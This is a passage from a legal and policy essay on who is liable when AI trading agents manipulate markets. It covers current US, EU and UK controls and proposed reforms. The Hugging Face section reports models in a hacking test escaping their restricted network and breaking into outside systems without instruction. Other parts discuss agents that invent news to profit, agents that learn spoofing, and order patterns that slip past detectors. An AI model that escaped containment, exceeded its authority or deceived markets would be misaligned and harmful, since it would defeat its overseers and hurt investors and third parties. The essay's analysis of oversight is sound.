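The CFTC has won a case against Ooki DAO, a defendant with no registered legal form and no named members. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members vote with tokens on how to run a blockchain program. The founders of the company bZeroX ran software that let people trade crypto with borrowed money. In August 2021 they transferred control of it to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. One founder had told the community that the transfer would prepare the project for new regulation.

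The CFTC sued the DAO in 2022. It delivered the court papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in the DAO's online forum. Judge William Orrick ruled that the DAO had received proper notice and was an unincorporated association, which can be sued under California law. Nobody came to court to defend it. In June 2023 the judge entered a default judgment, imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website taken offline.

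This helps against groups that hide behind software, but not against an agent alone with a wallet, because an association must consist of people who have joined together for a common purpose. Ooki had token holders who voted on how to run the program. The decision also came from one trial judge, and nobody contested the final judgment in court, so other courts may give it little weight.

The charges were also easier to prove than manipulation. The CFTC accused Ooki of offering leveraged trades outside a registered exchange, acting as a broker without registering, and failing to identify customers. None of those violations requires an intent to deceive. To prove spoofing, the agency would have to show that someone intended to cancel the orders. A vote by token holders to adopt a program might be enough if the program was designed to spoof, but not if it learned to spoof later.

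### The Hugging Face intrusion

Lawyers now often use an incident unrelated to trading to discuss these questions. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

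OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment with limited internet access. The models used substantial computing power to find a way onto the open internet, then targeted Hugging Face because they expected it to help them solve the test (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). No one had told them to attack it. Anthropic soon disclosed similar intrusions by its models at three organizations (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

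The law firm Mishcon de Reya thought the conduct would probably have violated the main US hacking statute if a person had done it, and suggested that the law might need an offense of carelessly or recklessly releasing a dangerous system. Above the Law, a legal news site, doubted that the test met the standard for criminal recklessness, because OpenAI had tried to contain the models and companies routinely remove safeguards for such tests. A June 2026 executive order tells the Justice Department to prioritize hacking cases against people "employing AI agents" to get data unlawfully, but it does not address agents acting on their own. Forkast, a crypto news site, pointed out that the order assumes a human is using the agent as a tool.

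Hall, the Davis Polk partner who asked what could replace scienter, also asked how regulators would respond if something like the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models happened in the securities markets. If the models had been trying to earn money and had spread false news about Hugging Face instead of hacking it, OpenAI would have been both developer and operator, and section 10(b) would have required proof that someone at OpenAI was at least reckless. The evidence of containment that made a hacking charge look weak would also have helped OpenAI in a section 10(b) case.

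The comparison also shows that identifying an agent's operator can depend on the operator coming forward. Hugging Face's chief executive suspected a leading AI lab only because the agent was so sophisticated. Exchange records would have made a trading agent easier to trace, but a false post from an anonymous account would have been about as hard to trace as the hack.

### What officials asked in 2026

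Members of Congress raised the question when brokers began letting customers connect outside agents. On June 23, Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, and several colleagues sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins 13 questions. They wrote that AI developers had so far "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework". They asked what liability developers bear when their agents trade for retail investors, and when an agent or its developer must register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC had studied the risk that agents trained on similar data would contribute to manipulation, or that agents would act on social media rumors and planted instructions.

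Their last question was whether the SEC's existing powers are enough or Congress must act. They wanted answers by July 31, but the SEC does not appear to have published any.

In September the CFTC (2026) announced a series of roundtables that would begin on October 28 with a session on AI and agentic finance. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading* (2026), one panel was to discuss whether and how the agency's rules apply when agents trade for people, and the agenda proposed no new rule.

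In his speech that day, the agency's chairman, Michael Selig, asked who is liable if an agent goes rogue. He gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on ether and spends them on groceries, and asked whether the software's developer would have to register, who would be responsible for what it did, and how a regulator could identify the customer behind its trades. According to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026), he said current rules assume that regulators can identify each participant and its role. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that Selig indicated the agency may write rules for AI used in trading and financial advice.

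Selig also floated "know-your-agent" checks. The name echoes the know-your-customer checks that banks and brokers already carry out, and an exchange or broker would presumably record who is behind each agent before accepting its orders. That would make it much easier to find the operator of an agent that spoofs on a futures exchange. It would do little about a decentralized exchange with no staff to perform the checks, or about a social media account opened with only an email address. Knowing who the operator is also would not help the CFTC prove that the operator wanted any order cancelled.

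## Duties that apply without proof of intent

A regulator that cannot prove intent may still be able to penalize a firm for poor controls. Brokers and other regulated trading firms must test their software, limit the orders it sends and look for signs of manipulation. A firm can break these rules even if its software never manipulated a market.

### The Market Access Rule

The main American rule on orders is Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC introduced in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange or a private trading venue, and covers their customers' orders as well as their own. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must check it against credit or capital limits. They must also reject orders that seem to be duplicates or to have a mistaken price or size.

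The broker must also manage the risk of breaking "regulatory requirements", which the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* defines as all securities laws and exchange rules that apply to market access. To catch spoofing, the broker must look for patterns across many orders, usually after they have arrived.

With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, it must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them annually based on periodic testing.

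The SEC first enforced the rule against Knight Capital, a large trading firm. In the summer of 2012, a technician copied new order-routing code to seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last one. On August 1, an obsolete function started up on that server. In about 45 minutes, Knight sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and it lost more than $460 million. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, and the SEC did not have to show that anyone intended to send those orders.

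Wedbush Securities admitted in 2014 that it had broken the SEC's market access rule, and it paid $2.44 million. It had let thousands of traders, many of them overseas and unknown to the firm, send orders through platforms whose risk settings it did not control. A broker with market access that accepts orders from customers' agents must also control those orders, whatever its customer contracts say about outside agents.

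### FINRA's rules for brokerage firms

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires a firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) explains that the firm must look for possible manipulation in its own accounts and those of its staff, and promptly investigate suspicious trades. FINRA's examiners had found firms that set alert thresholds too high or too low, reviewed alerts late, or missed patterns that took place over several days or involved several customers.

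A supplement to Rule 5210 comes close to banning layering without an intent test. It prohibits a frequent pattern in which someone places several orders at different prices on one side of the market, supply or demand changes, and that person trades on the other side before cancelling the first orders. The definition doesn't mention intent, and a firm can violate the rule by facilitating the pattern for a customer.

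Firms must also have procedures to review and test any trading algorithm they use, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015). The notice's more detailed advice is optional, and includes having someone other than the developer test the code, starting new strategies with a small pilot, and ensuring that staff can disable an algorithm in very few steps. FINRA warned that following all this advice might still not satisfy a firm's legal duties.

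FINRA Rule 2210, on communications with the public, requires a firm's posts to be fair and balanced and prohibits false, exaggerated or misleading claims. FINRA doesn't have to prove scienter. A firm that recommends a security to retail investors must disclose any financial interest in that security, if more than nominal, held by the firm or by staff closely involved in preparing the recommendation. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024) creates no new duties but confirms that the content standards apply whether a person or software generates the communication. A supervisor must usually approve retail material before the firm publishes it, but firms may review posts in interactive online forums afterwards, so a brokerage's automated agent could post there without prior human review.

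FINRA's advice on agents is newer and not binding. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) covers the annual report that FINRA published in December 2026. The report's suggested practices include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading systems. Taken literally, the last suggestion would rule out the "trade execution agents" that FINRA described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* in January. A firm may have good reasons to depart from the advice, but it should expect to explain them if its agent causes trouble.

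### Futures firms and the abandoned Regulation AT

The CFTC's Rule 166.3 requires firms and professionals registered with the agency to supervise diligently how their staff and legal agents handle customers' accounts and other registered business. A registrant violates the rule if its supervisory system is inadequate or its managers don't follow it. The agency does not need to prove that anyone spoofed. Although the rule is about supervising people, a registrant could not easily argue that an automated agent falls outside it, because somebody at the firm chose to run the software and is supposed to watch it.

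Many firms that trade futures only with their own money are not registered with the CFTC. Regulation AT, which the agency proposed in 2015, would have required some of them to register and would have set standards for testing, monitoring and pre-trade limits. It would also have let the agency inspect trading source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected strongly to this provision, and a revised version in 2016 did not satisfy them.

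The CFTC withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted three principles instead. They require futures exchanges to have rules that prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. All three duties fall on the exchange, so a private trading firm has to pass the exchange's checks but has no general duty to test its own agent.

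### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 17 of MiFID II, the main EU law on investment firms, places duties on firms whose software decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with little or no human intervention. These firms must have suitable limits, test and monitor their systems, and make sure that nobody can use those systems to break the Market Abuse Regulation. They must also notify their regulator that they trade this way.

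A technical standard known as RTS 6 supplies the details:

- The firm tests an algorithm before launch and before any substantial update, in an environment separate from the live market.
- It launches the algorithm with preset limits on matters such as the number of orders and the size of positions.
- Pre-trade controls limit each order's price, value and volume, and the number of messages the firm sends.
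- Real-time alerts reach staff within five seconds of the event that triggers them.
- A kill function can cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders immediately.
- An automated surveillance system checks the firm's trading for signs of manipulation.
- The firm assesses and validates its systems, algorithms and controls every year.

Under Article 16 of the Market Abuse Regulation, anyone who professionally arranges or executes trades must report suspicious orders and transactions to the regulator without delay. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even if the order was never executed. American brokers have a similar duty under anti-money-laundering law, generally for suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more.

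The UK has kept these rules. In August 2025 the FCA published a review of algorithmic trading controls at firms that trade with their own money. The review found weaknesses in how some firms documented their annual assessments, and it found surveillance systems that had not kept pace with the firms' trading. The next month the FCA said it planned no extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones.

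The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. Its April 2025 guidelines on crypto market abuse focus more on posts than most guidance does, because crypto traders use social media heavily. The guidelines cover how regulators should supervise and do not include a list of tests for operators.

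### How well the checks work

In a real market, it is hard to measure whether such controls catch misconduct and how much honest trading they prevent. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose et al., 2026) measured both in a simulator. It distinguished gates, which can reject an order before it reaches the market, from detectors, which look for suspicious patterns afterwards. Two Anthropic language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, traded in 1,680 short sessions with legitimate tasks, such as buying a set quantity cheaply.

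Neither model triggered the detectors for spoofing or layering. The only alerts came from self-matches, in which a model traded against its own waiting order. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions when it had neither a gate nor a reminder about conduct. Gates eliminated self-matches but reduced Sonnet's completed trading by about 15 percent. A one-sentence reminder reduced Sonnet's alerts with no detectable loss of trading. The reminder made Haiku trade less and had no detectable benefit.

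A count of zero alerts can also be meaningless. If a gate limits an agent's waiting orders to twice the quantity that others normally show at the best price, and a detector responds only at three times that quantity, the detector can never go off, however often the agent tries to place larger orders. Operators should therefore record rejected orders as well as alerts.

The researchers then used a search program to find order patterns that benefited from other traders' reactions without setting off the detectors. The detectors missed all of these patterns in 2,400 new simulated sessions, but many triggered alerts when the researchers replayed them on real price movements, which are rougher. A detector that learned from examples caught all 2,400, but it also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker. If those rates held for a broker that reviewed 1,000 honest sessions and 10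 manipulative ones, it would get 160 alerts, 150 of them false.

These percentages depend on a simplified market, and the learned detector was trained on the same family of patterns that it caught. Nandi and colleagues also tested only orders, so their results don't show whether a check on posts would work.

### A procedure for an agent that trades and posts

The agent that bought shares in a medical device maker, invented a hospital order and sold at $2.60 would need controls on both its trading and its posting. In the table, "regulated firm" means a brokerage or investment firm, and "private operator" means a person or unregistered firm.

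| Step | Regulated firm | Private operator |
|---|---|---|
| Test the agent's orders before launch | Required | Prudent |
| Test whether its posts precede its sales | Prudent | Prudent |
| Limit order size and value | Required | Prudent, though the broker applies its own limits |
| Restrict posts about assets it holds | Prudent | Prudent |
| Disclose holdings when recommending an asset | Required for FINRA firms and in the EU | Required in the EU; mostly prudent in the US |
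| Keep records of orders and business posts | Required | Prudent |
| Link each post to the agent's positions | Prudent | Prudent |
| Monitor orders for manipulation | Required | Prudent |
| Be able to cancel every order at once | Required in the EU and UK; FINRA suggests it | Prudent |
| Be able to stop every post at once | Prudent | Prudent |
| Review the controls every year | Required for market access and under RTS 6 | Prudent |
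| Report suspicious orders | Required | Not required |

Testing should start in a simulator whose other traders react to orders and read posts. The operator compares the fill rates of large and small orders and checks how soon the agent cancels orders on one side after trading on the other. The operator also compares how often the agent sells after a post with how often it sells at other times. For example, the agent might sell in the hour after 18 of its 30 posts (60 percent), but in only 12 of 120 similar hours without a post (10 percent). The operator should then repeat the test with the posts hidden from other traders. If the pattern or the profit disappears, the agent should not go live until someone has read the posts and found out why.

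The safest limit is to prevent the agent from posting about any asset that it holds, has an open order in, or has bet on through options. Using separate agents for trading and posting is not enough if the posting agent can see the positions or is rewarded for trading profit. An operator who wants commentary on its own holdings could have a person check the source of every factual claim and could block sales for a few days after each post, though it may then be unable to sell a share as the price falls.

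Software should generate the disclosure from the trading account's current positions and orders when the agent posts, because a fixed disclaimer can become misleading as soon as the agent trades. "We own 100,000 shares and have an order to sell them at $2.60" is much safer than "we may hold a position". In the EU, Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation requires people who recommend investments to present the information objectively and disclose their interests. It can apply to a private person who directly proposes an investment decision.

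For each post, the log should record the text and time, the sources the agent read, the agent's holdings and open orders, the model version, anyone who approved the post, and the trades that followed.

Alerts should go to a named person with the power to stop the agent, since Knight's 97 emails went to people who did not treat them as warnings. A shutdown has to cancel open orders, block new ones and revoke the agent's access to its social media accounts. It should also stop sales of any asset the agent has posted about falsely until the operator has saved the logs, publicly corrected the post and let the price adjust. The operator should rerun the tests on any new version of the model, because its behavior may change even if the instructions do not.

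### Who escapes these duties

In the United States, individuals trading their own money have almost none of the duties that apply without proof of intent. The same is true of many unregistered firms, including some that trade futures at high speed. Brokers or exchanges still check their orders, unless they trade tokens on a decentralized exchange.

Their posts don't go through a comparable check. FINRA's communications rule does not cover customers' posts, and a broker often doesn't know which social media accounts a customer's agent uses. In the UK, by contrast, anyone who promotes an investment in the course of business generally needs an authorized firm to make or approve the promotion, and breaking that rule is a crime.

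Rules on orders do little to fill the gap, because a pump-and-dump can consist of ordinary orders. The agent in the example bought 100,000 shares and later sold them. It cancelled no orders, never traded with itself and stayed within any sensible size limit, so a surveillance system monitoring only its orders would be unlikely to flag it. The evidence of manipulation is in the post. In the United States, an unregistered operator has no general duty to check such a post before publication, although the SEC might later sue over a careless falsehood under section 17(a)(2).

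## Proposals to change the law

Under current US law, a careful operator whose agent invented the hospital order unprompted can probably keep the resulting $60,000. Most proposed reforms are meant to change that result. The table applies the main proposals to that operator, a careless operator, and a careful operator whose agent was hijacked by an outsider.

| Rule | Unprompted, careful operator | Unprompted, careless operator | Hijacked, careful operator |
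|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) today | Not liable | Liable only if reckless | Not liable |
| Harm to the market, without intent | Liable | Liable | Probably liable |
| Negligence | Not liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Return of profits without fault | Loses the profit | Loses the profit | Loses the profit |
| General duty to supervise | Not liable | Penalty for poor controls | Not liable |

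### Defining manipulation by its effect

Law professor Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in *Legitimate Yet Manipulative* (2019) that, in cases about real trades, the SEC and CFTC should have to prove harm to the market as well as intent. Harm could mean interfering with the market's ability to price an asset, or creating conditions that unfairly reduce other traders' chances. She listed three warning signs of a distorted price: a dominant trader, volatile prices, and few other traders.

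In *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021), Fletcher proposed dropping the scienter requirement for trading algorithms and looking instead at the harm they do. She reasoned that algorithms cannot legally form intent and that the intent of the people behind them is often nearly impossible to determine, so the present rule encourages wrongdoers to hide behind software. A statute based on her idea might hold an operator liable if its agent's orders distort a price, whatever anyone intended. The operator of the agent that learned to place and cancel large bids would then be liable.

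Every large trade moves a price, and a court cannot call the new price distorted without some idea of the right one. A pension fund that spends a month buying shares in a small company may dominate a thin market and raise the price honestly. DRW's bids for interest-rate futures showed at least two of Fletcher's warning signs, yet DRW had good reason to think the contracts were underpriced. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, describes a dissenting school which holds that open markets check manipulation through real trades. That view does not address cancelled bids, because they are not real trades.

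Fletcher partly answers the objection by treating the warning signs as reasons to investigate rather than as proof. Copying the EU's rule on orders may be a better answer. That rule also covers misleading signals, so a court would not have to determine the correct price. Congress could add a defense for operators who show that their agent's orders made sense even if nobody reacted to them. Honest market makers could usually show this, but they would have to pay for the analysis.

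*AI Trading and the Limits of the EU MAR Enforcement Regime* recommends replacing tests of mental state with a test of market harm. The EU's administrative rule on orders is already close to a harm test. The change would matter more for criminal cases and for false posts, where a regulator must show that the operator knew or should have known the post was false.

### Negligence and strict liability

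Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness test could become a rule that makes operators liable for an agent's false posts and misleading orders if they failed to take reasonable care in testing and monitoring it. Unlike section 17(a)(2), the rule could cover an agent that spreads false bad news and then buys, and Congress could let investors sue under it.

American courts sometimes define reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge. A precaution is required if its cost, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, times the size of the loss, *L*:

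$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose a person can check a post for $5, and one post in 1,000 contains a false claim that costs investors $60,000. The expected loss per post is $60, so under a negligence rule the operator should pay for the check. If a hobbyist has the same error rate but each false post costs a few readers $500 in total, the expected loss per post is 50 cents and the hobbyist need not check. A negligence rule can therefore excuse some honest mistakes, though cautious operators may stop posting because they can't predict how a court would estimate these numbers.

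Yadav (2016) argued in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* that intent, negligence and strict liability all work badly for complex trading algorithms. An intent standard catches familiar schemes such as spoofing but misses programs that flood an exchange with cancelled orders as part of an otherwise lawful strategy.

She objects to a negligence standard because fast programs must predict the market, so some error is unavoidable. She cites a count of 18,520 sudden price spikes and crashes between 2006 and 2011, each over within about a second and a half. If regulators tolerate such errors, firms will take more risks. But if regulators set a strict standard, firms may trade more aggressively to recover the cost of precautions, and small errors will still spread when other programs react to them.

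Strict liability would make the operator pay no matter how careful it had been. Yadav compares a trading firm to a toy manufacturer that expects 5 percent of its toys to be defective. The manufacturer can set money aside, but the trading firm cannot estimate its losses, which might exceed everything it owns. Yadav writes that a firm that one small mistake could bankrupt might as well "go for broke".

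Yadav was writing about preset, high-speed programs, and her argument is weaker for the agent that invented the hospital order. Operators know that language models invent facts, and the losses from one small company's shares are limited. A false post that set off hundreds of other agents would be closer to her cases. Strict liability also seems unfair to the operator whose agent was hijacked, who may have had no way to prevent the harm.

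Bathaee also rejected strict liability and preferred a sliding scale, on which courts would relax the intent requirement when an AI system was less transparent or less closely supervised. A customer who switched off trade approvals would get less protection from the intent requirement than one who read each order. But people would have to guess where on the scale a court would put them.

A more modest rule would make operators return profits from their agents' manipulation even without a finding of fault. The operator in the hospital example would lose the $60,000 but face no fine. The rule would treat the operator whose agent was hijacked the same as the operator whose agent taught itself to manipulate. But it would compensate victims poorly if the agent gained far less than they lost, as in Byrd's spoofing experiment.

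Yadav proposed making an exchange strictly liable for losses from disruptive trading that originated there, to the extent that the trader could not pay. Exchanges would pool money in a "market disruption fund", which would pay victims and then pursue the trader. Exchanges see trouble first and can halt trading, but they earn fees from the busiest traders, so they need a reason to be strict. Yadav accepts that exchanges would raise their fees and that investors would end up paying much of the cost. The proposal would do little about false posts, because exchanges cannot monitor posts the way they monitor orders.

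### Wider duties to supervise and test

The last part of Scopino's article covers failure-to-supervise claims under the CFTC's Rule 166.3, including claims over automated trading. The CFTC can already bring these claims against registered firms. A broader rule could extend the duty to private firms and individuals by requiring anyone whose agent trades futures to supervise it diligently.

Supervision nearly always looks inadequate after something has gone wrong, so operators could be penalized for failures they could not practically have foreseen. Guidance on which tests are enough would reduce that risk. Yadav also warns that firms that understand their algorithms better than regulators do can bargain a fraud charge down to a lesser violation. Allowing claims for inadequate supervision would make such bargains easier, but if nobody intended fraud, a supervision penalty may be the only one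 available.

European proposals focus more on when testing happens. *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, considers the rules at each stage of a system's life. A rule based on this approach could require firms to retest an agent whenever they retrained it, even if nobody had changed the code. Current rules already require tests before a substantial update, but they are less clear about when continuous learning counts as one. *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, a report by the Dutch market regulator AFM, lists the parts of RTS 6 that might be harder to meet if a firm cannot explain its model.

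In *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, Azzutti (2024) looked for ideas in the EU's AI Act, which does not list algorithmic trading as a high-risk use. Listing it would impose duties on risk management, logging and human oversight, but investment firms already do much of this.

Kurshan and colleagues propose continuous supervision by software. Modules beside each model would block forbidden behavior within milliseconds, and the firm would run a second layer of checks. Regulators would run their own agents on anonymized data from many firms to look for collusion or instability. Independent auditors would check the whole arrangement. In their spoofing case study, the layers isolate a harmful agent while it is trading.

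An expert quoted by Euronews (2025) made the simpler suggestion that developers build circuit breakers into trading agents to stop them before they manipulate a market. Both ideas depend on software that can detect manipulation, but Nandi and colleagues found order patterns that their rule-based detectors missed every time. Firms would also resist sending regulators detailed data, as they resisted source-code inspection under Regulation AT.

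### Registering, identifying and insuring agents

Selig's "know-your-agent" checks would need a rule requiring brokers and exchanges to record who operates an agent before accepting its order. India's securities regulator adopted a similar rule for retail traders in February 2025. Exchanges there give algorithmic orders an identifying tag, and providers of algorithms whose logic users cannot see must register as research analysts. China's program trading rules, in force since October 2024, require traders to report their accounts and software before they start.

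Identification and registration rules make it easier to find an agent's operator, but they don't change who is liable. They also add costs for honest customers, and a manipulator can avoid them by trading on a decentralized exchange or posting from an unregistered account. Requiring identification seems worthwhile at brokers, which already know who their customers are. Requiring registration of every agent would be harder to justify, because a customer can create a new one by typing a paragraph of instructions.

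Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that an operator cannot pay. Insurers would probably require tests before covering an agent and charge more for one that can post without approval. But they have no claims history on which to base prices, and if many customers used the same model, one false headline could lead to thousands of claims on the same day.

### Making spoofing unprofitable

An exchange can discourage spoofing by charging for cancelled orders, without proving anything about the trader. A fee of 0.2 cents per cancelled share would take the entire $80 that the spoofer in the earlier example made by cancelling orders for 40,000 shares. But the market maker in the same example cancels 20,000 shares for every 1,000 it trades, so it would pay $40 in fees to earn about $10. To keep the same profit, it would have to widen the gap between its bid and offer from two cents to ten,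 and ordinary investors would pay the difference.

A tax of this size is realistic, because Italy introduced one in 2013. It charged high-speed traders 0.02 percent of the value of orders they cancelled or changed within half a second, above a daily threshold. That is 0.2 cents on a $10 share. Italy exempted market making, which protects honest dealers but gives spoofers a reason to pose as market makers.

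Requiring orders to stay open for a minimum time has similar problems. Michael Coscia's programs completed a round of spoofing in about two-thirds of a second, so a one-second minimum would have stopped them. It would also have kept traders from quickly cancelling many legitimate orders, since about a third of other high-frequency traders' large orders lasted no longer than a second. The JPMorgan traders who spoofed by hand could have adapted much more easily.

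The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in 2015, mainly to stop traders from racing to be fastest. An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second, keep them hidden, and then fill as many as it can at a single price. A spoofer cannot mislead anyone with a hidden bid, but if the exchange displays unfilled bids after each auction, a spoofer can leave a bid unfilled through one auction and cancel it before the next. Yadav adds that slower trading would give exchanges time to respond to trouble, though she notes that some experts think critics worry too much about speed.

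None of these designs would affect a pump-and-dump, in which the agent buys, posts and sells with ordinary orders.

### Penalties for AI-made misinformation

Law professor Tom Lin's 2025 article focuses on false information. The Regulatory Review's summary of the article, *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, cites a fake image of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly erased $500 billion in stock market value. Lin wants the SEC and Justice Department to seek higher penalties from brokers, asset managers and similar firms for AI-related misconduct, and to be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it.

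He models his proposal on the culpability score in the federal sentencing guidelines for organizations. A company starts with 5 points, which puts the fine at one to two times a base amount. An effective compliance program removes 3 points, which lowers the fine to between 0.4 and 0.8 times the base amount. If the base amount is $1 million, the program saves the company between $200,000 and $1.6 million. If misuse of AI added 3 points, a company without a program would pay $1.6 million to $3.2 million.

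Critics of regulation through enforcement say that it leaves firms uncertain and punishes similar conduct unevenly. Lin replies that regulators should publish clear guidance alongside the penalties. That would help, but a larger limitation is that Lin's proposal changes the size of the penalty and not who is liable, so it does not address an agent that lies unprompted. It is also aimed at financial firms, whereas the man behind the false soda ash articles in Sichuan was a private investor.

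Lin also proposes stress tests that show how financial firms would react to false data. Wang and Saxena's simulated crash, in which 400 agents sold on one fake headline, suggests such tests would be useful. According to Temple Law School's *Artificial Intelligence, Misinformation, and Market Misconduct*, Lin advises retail investors to hold passive investments for the long term, which protects them from some manipulation without any new rule.

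Members of Congress have also proposed tougher penalties. A 2023 Senate bill, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, would have allowed triple penalties for securities violations involving manipulated media, but it lapsed. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, which two House members introduced in November 2025, would raise the maximum penalties for wire fraud and some other crimes when committed with AI. It will lapse too unless Congress passes it by January 3, 2027.

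A law against careless false posts by people outside the industry would raise harder questions about free speech. Rauterberg (2025), in *How Artificial Intelligence Will Shape Securities Regulation*, writes that the SEC "is and always has been in the content moderation business", but his examples are mostly rules about what public companies must and may not say. An unpaid person who posts a mistaken view about a company has a stronger claim to protection than the company does. Congress could limit the chilling effect on speech by covering only operators who hold a position in the asset, or by requiring an agent's posts to disclose its operator's position.

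### The case for waiting

Regulators have mostly refrained from making new rules on financial AI. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a 2023 proposal that would have required brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts of interest in their predictive software. The CFTC's October 2026 roundtable covered how existing rules apply to agents, although Selig has indicated that new ones may follow. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed giving ESMA direct supervision of major trading venues and crypto firms. This would go partway toward the centralized enforcement some scholars want, but the proposal did not include a new liability rule for agents.

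There are good reasons for this caution. Nobody appears to have documented a real agent that learned to manipulate a market unprompted. Existing law already covers operators who instruct an agent to deceive, knowingly let it continue or recklessly ignore the danger, and regulated firms must supervise their software. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes an article by the firm's lawyers on how section 10(b) and the wire fraud statute may apply to AI-driven trading, though it also covers the difficulty of proving intent. A rule written now might fit researchers' simulated markets better than real ones, and lawful traders would bear its costs immediately.

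Waiting to change the law is also risky, because a new criminal law cannot apply to past conduct and the first real case may be impossible to recognize if the operator has deleted the agent's logs. A duty to keep an agent's instructions, logs and test results would therefore be more useful now than a new liability standard. It would cost little if brokers and developers stored the records automatically, and it would not punish anyone for an honest mistake or stop a market maker from cancelling an order.
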